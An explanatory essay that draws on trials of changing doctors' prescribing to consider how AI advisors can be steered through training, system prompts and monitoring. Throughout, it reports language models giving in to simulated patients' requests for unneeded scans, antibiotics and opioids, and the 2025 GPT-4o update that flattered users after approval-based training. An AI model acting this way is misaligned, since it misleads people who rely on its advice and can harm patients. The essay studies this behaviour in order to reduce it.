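# What trials on changing clinicians' prescribing suggest for steering AI advisors

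## Prescribers, AI advisors and the ways to steer each

A prescriber is a clinician who can order drugs for a patient. Researchers have run hundreds of randomised trials of ways to change what prescribers order, mostly with doctors. Many try to reduce treatment that guidelines advise against, such as antibiotics for acute bronchitis. The methods are mild: a message on the screen, a different default dose on the order form, a regular report on past prescriptions, or a letter comparing a doctor's prescribing rate with that of colleagues.

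An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends a course of action to a person. Most are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. Like clinicians who prescribe poorly, they can go along with a user's request even when the evidence is against it. Developers have several ways to correct this, and the prescribing trials may help predict which will work. How well the trials predict this depends on why each method works on clinicians, and on whether a model has anything similar for the method to act on.

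### Why researchers study prescribing so often

*Audit and feedback* (2026), a review by Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, covers 292 randomised studies of measuring professionals' past decisions and reporting the results back to them. Prescribing was the target in 138 of the studies, more than any other practice, and physicians received the feedback in 237.

Part of the reason is that a prescription leaves a record of the drug, the date and the prescriber, so a researcher can measure the outcome of a trial without interviewing anyone or sitting in on a visit. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, publishes files on individual prescribers. *Top publications for advancing state and local health department antimicrobial stewardship programs* describes Gouin and colleagues' analysis of the 2019 files, which traced 59 million antibiotic prescriptions to 697,065 prescribers.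 The 10% of prescribers with the highest volume wrote 41% of those prescriptions.

Prescription counts reveal little about the quality of care unless they are compared with a standard, such as clinical guidelines. In *Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios*, Song, Kannan and colleagues (2022) picked 14 situations in which guidelines and trials distinguish better care from worse, such as prescribing statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) for patients with chronic coronary artery disease. *Guideline Adherence in Antibiotic Prescribing to Patients with Respiratory Diseases* reports that about half of the patients with bronchitis, sinusitis, strep throat or tonsillitis received an antibiotic when the guidelines gave no reason for one.

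Clinicians with similar patients also prescribe very differently, which suggests there is room for change. Song and colleagues compared 8,788 physicians with others of the same specialty in the same US metropolitan area. Among cardiologists, the best-performing fifth had 54% to 71% of their coronary patients on a statin, depending on the area, and the worst-performing fifth had 31% to 43%. After adjustment for patients' age, sex, health risk and neighbourhood, the gap was still 24 to 33 percentage points. Antibiotic prescribing varied more widely. In about a million visits for respiratory infections at US veterans' clinics, *Variation in Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing for Acute Respiratory Infections* found that the top tenth of providers prescribed an antibiotic at 95% or more of visits and the bottom tenth at 40% or fewer. Fever, age and other illnesses made little difference, although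 the records lacked some clinical details that may have influenced the decision.

Differences in prescribing between doctors matter to patients. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared doctors within the same hospital who treated Medicare patients with no opioid prescription in the six months before an emergency visit. Low-intensity prescribers gave opioids to 7.3% of these patients and high-intensity prescribers to 24.1%. The two groups of patients looked similar, but those who saw a high-intensity prescriber had 30% higher odds of long-term opioid use over the following year. Emergency patients rarely choose their doctor, so this comparison is closer to an experiment than most studies of prescribing variation.

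Variation is not the same as error, however, and estimates differ on how much of it is due to the individual clinician. *Antibiotic prescription variation down to individuals*, a news report on the veterans study, attributes 59% of the variation to individual providers, 28% to clinics and 13% to hospital centres. *Factors contributing to the variation in antibiotic prescribing*, a systematic review, cites a study in which 70% of the variation was between visits to the same physician and only 6% was between physicians. The two results may be compatible, because the veterans figures add up to 100% and so seem to leave out differences between one provider's own visits. In *The Hidden Influences*, a study of many kinds of medical service, patient characteristics accounted for 18.9% of the variation, the practice for 10.2%, and the physician's demographics and job for 6.0%, which left much of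 it unexplained.

A letter to the heaviest prescribers is meant to bring their rates closer to those of other clinicians. A message on the screen at each visit can also reach the many clinicians with ordinary rates who sometimes prescribe unnecessarily.

### How a trial of prescribers works

In a randomised trial, the intervention is assigned by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Drug trials usually randomise patients, but trials of prescribers often randomise whole practices, a design called a cluster trial. *Talking in primary care (TIP)*, the plan for a British trial of communication training, explains that clinicians in one practice share knowledge and patients, so training some of them would also affect the others. A doctor also can't use a new skill with one patient and set it aside for the next. Cluster trials need more participants, and they can also introduce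 bias. *Improving the care for people with acute low-back pain* points out that staff who know which group their practice is in may recruit different patients. Trials that count every eligible visit in the records largely avoid that problem.

Suppose ten practices receive monthly feedback on their antibiotic prescribing for acute bronchitis and ten others receive no feedback. The invented figures below give the share of bronchitis visits that end in an antibiotic prescription.

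| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback practices | 50% | 35% | −15 points |
| Control practices | 48% | 43% | −5 points |

It would be wrong to credit the feedback with the whole 15 points, because prescribing also fell where nobody received any. A mild winter or a new guideline might have lowered it everywhere. Comparing the two final rates, 35% and 43%, gives 8 points, but that ignores the higher starting rate of the feedback practices. The difference-in-differences estimate deals with both problems. It is the change in the treated group minus the change in the control group:

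(35 − 50) − (43 − 48) = −15 − (−5) = −10 percentage points.

The estimate assumes that, without feedback, the treated practices would have changed by the same 5 points as the controls. Randomisation makes this assumption reasonable, and more so as the number of practices grows.

A percentage point is one unit on the scale from 0% to 100%, whereas a relative change is the fall divided by the level it started from. In the example, the feedback practices would have reached 45% without feedback and reached 35% with it, a fall of 10 points, or 22% in relative terms. Reports often fail to distinguish the two. *Effect of behavioral interventions on inappropriate antibiotic prescribing among primary care practices* (Meeker, Linder, Fox and colleagues, 2016) describes a cluster trial in 47 US practices. A trade press article on the trial, MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic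 prescribing*, said two of the interventions cut inappropriate prescribing by "5.2% and 7.0%", but those figures are percentage points. From a starting rate of 20%, a relative fall of 7% would leave prescribing at 18.6%, while a fall of 7 points would leave it at 13%.

Being in a prescribing trial usually affects the control group too. Meeker told MDedge that the control clinicians had volunteered, knew the researchers were monitoring them, and prescribed relatively few antibiotics to begin with. Such a trial therefore measures what an intervention adds when clinicians already know they are being monitored.

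### Three places to steer a model

Researchers running a trial can only influence a clinician through what the clinician sees, hears and expects. Developers can influence an AI advisor this way too, but they can also alter the advisor itself.

That alteration happens in training, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights as the model processes examples. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in the model's network, and they strongly influence its output for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pre-training, which gives a model its broad knowledge, from post-training, which refines its behaviour. Fine-tuning is a form of post-training in which the developer continues training the model on additional data chosen for a purpose, such as a collection of radiological images. Learning from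 human ratings, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements of a model's answers as a reward, and shifts the weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message. It changes the model's input but not its weights. A company could use one to tell an AI health advisor never to suggest antibiotics for a cold. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks instructions to the company's models by authority, with OpenAI's own first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Users do not normally see the system prompt. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use system prompts to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

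*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) distinguishes prompting, which can only select among behaviours the fixed model can already produce, from fine-tuning, which changes what the model can produce. Prompts are also not fully reliable. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) calls prompting the dominant approach to steering, but starts from cases in which models fail to follow their system prompts. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025), fine-tuning on as few as 100 examples gave a model a conversational tone more dependably than a system prompt did. That experiment tested style in a model that is tiny by current standards, so it is weak evidence about a leading model's judgement. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes another technique, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs and is unlike any of the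 clinical methods.

Deployment-time monitoring means that people or other software check a model's outputs after the model is released. A filter may block a harmful answer before it reaches the user, or staff may track complaints and usage over several weeks. Monitoring alone does not change the weights or the system prompt, so it improves later advice only if someone acts on the findings.

One episode from 2025 involved all three. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning more prone to agree with users when the evidence didn't support them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the likely cause to training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which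 had kept sycophancy in check. Tests before release looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Staff monitored early use and saw the problem by Sunday, April 27. They changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it does not separate the effect of changing the prompt from that of restoring the model. Still, it shows how the safeguards worked in sequence. Monitoring revealed a problem that the tests had missed, the system prompt was the quickest thing to change, and the full remedy required replacing the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) describes how developers now commonly combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less harm.

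### The levers, and a test for each

Most of the methods in the prescribing trials are nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing incentives much. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes* gives examples from the software clinicians use to write orders: default doses, reminders, and menus that list the preferred drug first.

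*A Systematic Review of Nudge Interventions to Optimize Medication Prescribing* (Talat, Schmidtke and colleagues, 2022) found 20 nudge interventions in studies published up to 2019 and counted 16 as effective. That count somewhat overstates how well nudges work, because only six of the 15 studies were randomised and the reviewers accepted each study's own conclusion about whether its intervention had worked. The framework they applied, which links types of influence to the human tendencies behind them, is more useful here. The right-hand column below draws on it and on Cochrane's account of feedback.

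| Lever | What the clinician meets | What it is thought to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-time prompt | A message or request while making the decision | Attention, which goes to what is new and seems relevant |
| Accountable justification | A required written reason for an order, which others can read in the patient's record | Concern for reputation and self-image |
| Default | An option that takes effect unless the clinician picks another | The tendency to go along with pre-set options |
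| Audit and feedback | A report on the clinician's own past decisions | Awareness of a gap between practice and target |
| Peer comparison | A report that sets the clinician's rate beside that of colleagues | The pull of what others do |

For each lever, we ask what it acts on in a person and whether a model has anything that plays the same part. Having to write down a reason may restrain a doctor because colleagues will read it. A model has no colleagues whose opinion could affect its career, so if writing down a reason improves its advice, it must do so in some other way. The answers about people are less certain than the table suggests. None of the 15 studies that Talat and colleagues reviewed explained in detail how its researchers had identified the causes of poor prescribing, so the right-hand column is largely theory.

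Clinicians and AI models may also respond similarly to a nudge for different reasons. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight language models a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player picks one of several baskets of prizes and can pay to uncover what each contains. Defaults, suggestions and cheaper access to some of the information all changed the models' choices, and did so much more than they had changed people's. The models are now at least a generation old, and the study tested them in a game rather than as advisors. Still, fatigue and time pressure, which are common explanations for why a busy doctor accepts a default, cannot explain the models' responses. If the causes differ, the conditions under which a nudge fails may differ too, and a trial in clinicians cannot identify those conditions for a model.

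## The behaviour to be changed: unneeded treatment and giving way to requests

Viruses cause the vast majority of colds and short-term coughs, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses. Doctors know this but often prescribe antibiotics anyway. In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) studied a US video-consultation service that trained its clinicians in when to use antibiotics and how to explain a refusal. The researchers excluded patients with any other condition that might call for an antibiotic. The clinicians still prescribed antibiotics at 9.8% of visits for upper respiratory infections and 30.2% of visits for bronchitis.

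Language models can fail in much the same way. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked five models medical questions. One part of the experiment used only trials in which the model answered correctly and a simulated user then insisted on a false claim. In 7% of these trials, the model switched to the user's wrong answer. Teaching more medicine is unlikely to fix either failure, because the doctor and the model already had the right answer.

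### What patients want, and what doctors think they want

Estimates of how many patients expect an antibiotic vary widely. The narrative review *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care* gives figures from 10% among patients with respiratory symptoms in China to 74% in surveys of parents in Greece and Palestine whose children were well at the time.

A doctor's impression of what the patient wants seems to affect prescribing more than the patient's actual wishes. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* covers outpatients with acute cough in several countries. Patients who expected an antibiotic had about twice the odds of getting one (the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it). Patients who asked for one had no higher odds than the rest. When the clinician thought the patient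 wanted one, the odds were 12 times as high. Part of that may be hindsight, since a doctor who has just prescribed an antibiotic has a reason to think the patient wanted it.

Doctors in the same study guessed that 93% of patients were satisfied, close to the actual figure of about 95%, but they identified the dissatisfied patients barely better than chance. Not getting an antibiotic lowered satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for one.

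Some trials have tested a compromise, the delayed prescription, which the patient uses only if the illness does not improve. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* lists three trials that compared it with an immediate prescription. In the first, 96% of patients given a delayed prescription were satisfied, against 94% of those given an immediate one. The figures were 93% against 96% in the second trial and 77% against 91% in the third. In the last two, patients with a delayed prescription were also much less likely to believe that antibiotics work for such infections (60% against 87%, and 46% against 76%). A doctor who gives way to a request may therefore make future requests more likely.

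### Patients' ratings of their doctors

NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018), a commentary by an infectious-disease doctor, gives the main figures from a 2018 study by Kathryn Martinez and colleagues of patient satisfaction at a US telemedicine service. Of 8,437 patients with respiratory infections, 66% received an antibiotic, and individual physicians' rates ranged from 19% to 90%. Physicians who prescribed more antibiotics had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. To reach the top quarter for satisfaction, a physician had to prescribe antibiotics at least half the time. Almost all physicians in the top tenth prescribed them at more than three-quarters of visits.

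These ratings counted towards each physician's overall satisfaction score. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are physicians overprescribing antibiotics to get higher ratings from patients?* reports that Martinez told NPR that worry about the scores could be leading physicians to prescribe. The study shows that patients give higher ratings when they are prescribed antibiotics, but it can't establish that physicians prescribe them to get those ratings.

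How much a refusal lowers a doctor's ratings also depends on how the doctor refuses. In Kambam and colleagues' service, where clinicians had learned to explain a refusal, antibiotic prescribing for upper respiratory infections was almost 75% below published telemedicine rates. Patients still gave five stars after 92.4% of visits with no prescription, compared with 97.7% with an antibiotic and 95.6% with some other drug. One-star ratings made up 2.4% of ratings after visits with no prescription and 0.1% after visits with an antibiotic. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) reports that paediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics to children than other doctors did and still had 50% higher odds of a five-star rating.

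### Nineteen models and a patient who never gives up

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SycoEval-EM*, put 19 language models in the doctor's place. One of the 19, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also played the emergency patient in every conversation. The patient wanted one of three things that guidelines advise against:

- a CT scan for a two-day migraine-type headache with no warning signs
- an antibiotic for eight days of sinus trouble that was probably viral
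- an opioid for back pain that began three days earlier, after lifting

In each conversation, the patient used one of five tactics: voicing fear of a catastrophe, citing friends or other doctors who had said yes, demanding and challenging, treating the matter as already decided, or citing supposed research. It was instructed to acknowledge each refusal briefly and then return to the request. Every conversation ran for ten exchanges. Five runs of each combination gave 75 conversations per model and 1,425 in all.

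The main result is the acquiescence rate, the share of conversations in which the doctor model grants an unjustified request. A panel of three of the 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided by majority vote whether the doctor model had agreed to the request. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Flash's votes barely changed the results. Two physicians independently rated 95 of the conversations and agreed almost perfectly with the panel.

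The rate ranged from 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini, to 100%, for Mistral Medium 3.1. Seven models were below 10% and six were above 50%. The table gives the averages and some instructive cases. Each model's rate for a given request is based on only 25 conversations.

| Model | CT scan | Antibiotic | Opioid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 models | 44.0% | 37.9% | 27.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
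| GPT-5 | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 60% | 12% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 52% | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 100% | 64% |

GPT-5's results show the risk of testing an advisor on only one kind of request. It refused every opioid and every antibiotic but agreed to about half of the scans. Peng and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that this is because the harms of opioids are vivid and common in the text models learn from, whereas the harms of a needless scan are slow and diffuse. Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 Mini gave in almost half the time, while GPT-4.1 Nano, an older and very small model from the same company, gave in 9.3% of the time.

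The choice of tactic made little difference, far less than the choice of model to play the doctor. Rates varied only from 35.1% to 39.3% across tactics, although the study was too small to detect gaps of less than about 15 points.

Every doctor model had the relevant guidelines in its system prompt, so lack of access to them does not explain the results. Peng and colleagues conclude that a prompt alone cannot make an advisor safe. That is probably right for the weaker models, but the study's prompt was mildly worded. It told the model to "consider" the guidelines, and added that patient satisfaction and reducing anxiety were important and had to be balanced against sound advice. The study also had no version without the guidelines and none with an easy-going patient, so it can't show how much the guidelines helped, or how often a model would have offered the scan without pressure from the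 patient. A real patient may also accept a good explanation, which the simulated patient could not do.

### Newer models

Peng and colleagues ran their tests in October 2025, and the leading companies have released stronger models since. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models behind the two most widely used chat assistants. In each test, a model read one of 1,391 cases and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any clinical facts.

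The models adopted the patient's diagnosis 23.2% of the time on average, and 32.1% of the time when it was wrong but close to the correct one. In those close cases, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 10.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have a disease the researchers had made up, the figures were 0% and 2.8%.

Pushback changes a model's diagnosis more often than we would find by counting only the cases in which the model adopts the patient's view. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the near-miss conversations, mostly to one the patient had never suggested. Across the nine models, a patient who voiced doubt without naming an illness changed the diagnosis more often than most patients who named one.

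These rates concern diagnoses, so they don't show whether newer models have become better at refusing requests for scans and antibiotics. Other tests from 2026 also find that the problem persists. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) finds that GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave in as pressure rose. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) reports frequent shifts towards unsafe agreement among 20 models.

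### Approval as a reward

Training on people's approval probably contributes to this behaviour. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Its training reward included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI said can favour agreeable answers. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

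Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. Its first public statement, quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

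A thumbs-up for an AI advisor has the same weakness as a star rating for a doctor, because it comes from the person who made the request, usually before anyone can know whether the advice was good. The harms come later, and some, such as antibiotic resistance, affect other people.

Some invented arithmetic shows when a small preference for agreement can do damage. Suppose a developer rewards an AI health advisor with a mixture of approval and a separate check on quality, where *w* is the weight on approval:

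reward = *w* × approval + (1 − *w*) × quality

If approval matches the ratings from Kambam and colleagues' patients, who gave five stars 97.7% of the time with an antibiotic and 92.4% with nothing, it favours the needless antibiotic by 5.3 points. If the quality check catches every needless antibiotic, it favours refusal by 100 points, and prescribing gets the higher reward only when the weight on approval, *w*, is above 95%. If the check catches one in 50, it favours refusal by 2 points, and prescribing gets the higher reward once *w* passes 27%. The danger depends less on how much people like agreement than on how often something else in the training detects the error. This fits OpenAI's view that the update went wrong by weakening the main reward signal. Because the company made several changes at once, nobody outside it can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

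The comparison with clinics has limits. Ratings can influence a doctor through pay, rankings or a wish to be liked, but a doctor who thinks the scores are foolish can ignore them. In training, the reward changes a model's weights directly. A change in reward also affects everyone who uses the model, whereas a doctor's ratings affect only that doctor's patients. On the other hand, the developer controls the reward, can measure the result before release, and can restore an earlier version of the model. A clinic can leave visits for respiratory infections out of its satisfaction scores, but it can't return its doctors to an earlier state.

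### Changing one's mind for a reason

An advisor that never changed its answer would be as bad as one that always gave way. Suppose a patient with sinus trouble mentions that the symptoms improved and then got worse. That is evidence of a bacterial infection, and guidelines allow an antibiotic. If the patient instead says that a previous doctor always prescribed one, the medical facts have not changed. Either remark might lead the advisor to recommend an antibiotic it had first advised against, so counting changed answers cannot distinguish good judgement from sycophancy.

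Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, separate the two by varying them independently. They wrote 36 scenarios in 12 fields, including healthcare, each built around one claim, such as that a patient should receive antibiotics. Every scenario has four versions: with new evidence, with pressure from someone who has a stake in the answer, with both, and with neither. Evidence and pressure always favour the same conclusion. The effect of each is its average effect with and without the other:

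evidence effect = ½ × [(evidence only − neither) + (both − pressure only)]

pressure effect = ½ × [(pressure only − neither) + (both − evidence only)]

When answers fall into categories, each difference is the probability that the first version's answer is closer to the favoured conclusion than the second's, minus the probability of the reverse. It ranges from −1 to 1.

When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked whether it supported the claim, evidence moved its answer by 0.35 and pressure by 0.12. When it was asked to recommend an action, evidence had no clear effect (−0.04) and pressure moved its answer by 0.18. This resembles a doctor who knows that an illness is viral and prescribes antibiotics anyway. But the pattern is fragile. In a separate check on the same model, evidence moved the recommended action more than pressure did, and the paper shows that results can change with the settings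 used to generate answers. Neither evidence nor pressure had a clear effect on the actions Llama3.1-8B recommended. The study's method is more useful than its numbers, because all the models it tested are far smaller than those behind the leading assistants.

Guo and Cui also tried telling models to resist pressure. With Gemma3-12B, this reduced movement in the direction of the pressure by about 9 points on a 100-point probability scale, but total movement rose by about 7 points because some answers began to move the opposite way. An advisor like that might refuse an antibiotic because the patient asked for it, even though some patients who ask do need one. Telling Gemma both to resist pressure and to update on evidence worked better, and made it respond more to evidence when pressure was present. The results for the other two models were inconclusive.

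False evidence is harder to classify because it is pressure presented as fact. Ping and colleagues had some users cite invented medical sources. When the false claim came in the user's first message, citing several invented sources raised the rate at which models accepted it from 2.0% to 3.1%. When the model had already answered correctly, citing them lowered the rate from 8.7% to 5.7%. The models' written reasoning suggests this difference arose because they examined the sources more closely once they had their own answer to compare them with.

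### Antibiotic choices when nobody is asking

*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (2026) covers 493 admissions to a Bucharest hospital between 2020 and 2024. The researchers gave an OpenAI model a summary of each admission and data on local antibiotic resistance, then compared its choices with what the doctors had prescribed in the first 24 hours. They counted how often each chose certain powerful antibiotics, which hospitals try to hold in reserve, without a recorded sign of severe illness or resistant bacteria. The doctors did so in 17.0% of cases and the model in 4.9%.

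The model's restraint did not obviously leave patients without effective drugs. In the 158 cases with usable laboratory results, the model's choice was active against the patient's bacteria in 110, compared with 97 for the doctors' choice. But these cases were not typical, and no patient took the drugs the model picked.

The comparison also favours the model in some ways. The model worked from a tidy summary, and the researchers' rules reward the narrow, guideline-like choices that models tend to make when a summary mentions no special risk. Since every patient in the sample had received an antibiotic, the study mostly tests which drug to choose and provides little evidence on whether to treat at all. The model recommended no antibiotic in five cases. Together with Peng and colleagues' results, the comparison suggests that models struggle more with insistent patients than with the medical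 decision itself. A firmer conclusion would require testing the same model on the same decision with and without pressure from the patient.

### Pressures that only clinicians face

Giving way saves a doctor time. Another telemedicine study by Martinez's group covered 13,438 visits, according to I.M. Matters' *Shorter telemedicine visits for respiratory tract infections associated with antibiotic prescribing* (2018). Contagion's *Telemedicine visit length* reports that consultations in the study averaged 6.6 minutes when the doctor prescribed an antibiotic and 7.5 minutes when the doctor prescribed nothing. That difference adds up over a full day of patients. A model has no patients waiting, and in SycoEval-EM giving in did not even end the conversation early, because every conversation ran to ten exchanges.

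Doctors also fear missing a serious illness. The Bucharest study cites research that links the wrong first antibiotic in severe infections to more deaths, which gives doctors a reason to choose a stronger drug just in case. Some choices classed as errors under the study's rules may be reasonable caution by doctors who had to decide before the test results came back.

Peng and colleagues point out that doctors face professional and legal consequences and models do not, and suggest that this may make it easier for a model to give in to requests. But the threat of a lawsuit can also push a doctor to give in, since an unnecessary scan is easier to defend in court than a missed tumour. Models may have picked up the same caution from text that doctors wrote. If so, longer appointments or legal protection, which could make it easier for a doctor to refuse, would not help a model do the same.

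## Prompts and written reasons at the moment of decision

Many attempts to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescribing have relied on teaching. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for the trial by Meeker and colleagues, points out that these attempts assume clinicians prescribe antibiotics for colds because they don't know the guidelines. A prompt shown to clinicians while the order is on the screen does not rely on that assumption. It may suggest another treatment, add information about the patient or ask for a written reason.

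The developer of an AI advisor can put a reminder in the system prompt or have the model reason in writing before it answers. Both are cheap and require no retraining.

### The trial by Meeker and colleagues

Meeker and colleagues enrolled 248 clinicians in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Every clinician received a lesson on the antibiotic guidelines. The researchers then randomised the practices to receive none, some or all of three interventions for 18 months:

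- Suggested alternatives: the ordering software offered a list of treatments other than antibiotics.
- Accountable justification: the software asked a clinician who was ordering an antibiotic to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician typed nothing, the record showed that there was no justification. Cancelling the order removed the request.
- Peer comparison: clinicians received emails that compared their prescribing with that of the practice's or region's best performers.

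In this factorial design, three interventions, each present or absent, make eight combinations, and every practice helps to estimate the effect of all three. The method works best when the interventions do not strengthen or weaken one another. Meeker and colleagues found no significant interaction, but with about six practices per combination they could easily have missed a modest one.

The outcome was the share of visits that ended in an antibiotic prescription. The researchers counted only visits for colds and similar infections, acute bronchitis and influenza, for which guidelines advise against antibiotics, and left out patients with chronic illnesses or a second infection. They analysed 14,753 visits from the 18 months before the interventions and 16,959 from the 18 months during them.

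| Group | Start | Month 18 | Change in points | Difference from control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | −11.0 | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −16.0 | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −18.1 | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −16.3 | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |

For accountable justification, the difference-in-differences is:

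(5.2 − 23.2) − (13.1 − 24.1) = −18.0 − (−11.0) = −7.0 percentage points.

The table lists the first change as −18.1 because the researchers subtracted before rounding. The fall in the control practices was more than half as large as the fall in the justification practices, and the control clinicians had only the lesson and the knowledge that researchers were watching.

Accountable justification has the largest estimated effect, but the three intervals overlap too much to show which intervention works best. The published conclusion lists justification and peer comparison as effective but omits suggested alternatives, whose interval just includes zero. Yet the estimate for suggested alternatives is only 0.2 points smaller than the one for peer comparison. It is also less precise, and the data are as consistent with a fall of almost 8 points as with no effect. The published p-value for this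 group, 0.66, looks much worse than the interval because it comes from a different test, of whether prescribing followed a different path over the 18 months.

The ranking also depends on the scale, and peer comparison ranks ahead of justification when reductions are measured proportionally. Control practices ended at 54% of their starting prescribing rate. If rates in the other practices had fallen by the same proportion, they would have reached 12.6% with justification and 10.8% with peer comparison. The actual rates were 59% and 66% lower, respectively.

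*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports a smaller pilot of the same three interventions, with less encouraging results. The prescribing rate for illnesses that do not require antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but none of the interventions was significantly associated with that rate. Once the overall rate has fallen to about 5%, any single intervention has little room to reduce it further. The pilot also suggests that joining a study can by itself greatly change prescribing, although there was no comparison group outside the study to confirm this.

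Asking for a written reason could affect a clinician by interrupting a habit, taking some effort, and exposing a weak decision to colleagues. Meeker and colleagues tested all of these together, so their results cannot show which one mattered.

### A prompt that shows the patient's own risk

Hospital doctors usually have to choose an antibiotic for pneumonia before laboratory tests identify the bacteria. Many choose an extended-spectrum drug, which also works against certain resistant bacteria, in case the patient has one of them. The INSPIRE trials tested a prompt that responds to this worry with an estimate of the risk. In the pneumonia trial, published in 2024, Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, describe how it worked:

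1. A doctor outside intensive care orders an extended-spectrum drug during the patient's first three days in hospital.
2. The software estimates the patient's risk of infection with the bacteria that call for that drug. It uses more than 50 variables, including past infections, recent antibiotics and test results from other patients at the same hospital.
3. If the risk is below 10%, a prompt recommends a standard antibiotic, which the doctor can substitute with one click.
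4. The doctor can also reject the advice and continue with the original order.

The researchers randomised 59 community hospitals. Twenty-nine received the prompts, together with education and feedback on prescribing, and 30 continued with their usual efforts to improve antibiotic use. The outcome counted each extended-spectrum drug once for every day a patient received it. In the prompt hospitals, use fell from 613.9 to 428.5 drug-days per 1,000 patient-days. In the other hospitals it fell from 633.0 to 615.2. Dividing one relative change by the other gives:

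(428.5 ÷ 613.9) ÷ (615.2 ÷ 633.0) = 0.70 ÷ 0.97 = 0.72.

Use was an estimated 28.4% lower (interval 22.2% to 34.1%) than it would have been if the prompt hospitals had followed the same trend as the others. Patients in the prompt hospitals did not stay significantly longer or move to intensive care significantly sooner.

The same approach worked for other infections. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (2024) reports a 17.4% reduction in extended-spectrum antibiotic use among patients with urinary infections. CIDRAP News' *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds* reports reductions of 28% for skin and soft-tissue infections and 35% for abdominal infections. Use after the third day also fell, by 11% to 23% depending on the infection, even though the prompts covered only the first three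 days. Doctors had started most of these drugs in those first days, so a better first choice carried over into the rest of the stay.

Prescribing changed even for patients with cancer, whose doctors had more reason to be cautious because weakened immunity can hide the signs of a severe infection. In *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026) analyzed 36,861 such patients from the four trials and found that extended-spectrum antibiotic use fell by 17% to 27%.

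The prompt itself changed few orders, however. In the pneumonia trial, it appeared for 4,718 of the 22,782 patients in the prompt hospitals. Doctors switched to a standard drug for 591 patients, or 12.5% of those for whom the prompt appeared and 2.6% of all pneumonia patients in those hospitals. A larger difference arose before any prompt could appear, when doctors in the prompt hospitals chose an extended-spectrum drug for 26.1% of patients, compared with 35.5% in the other hospitals.

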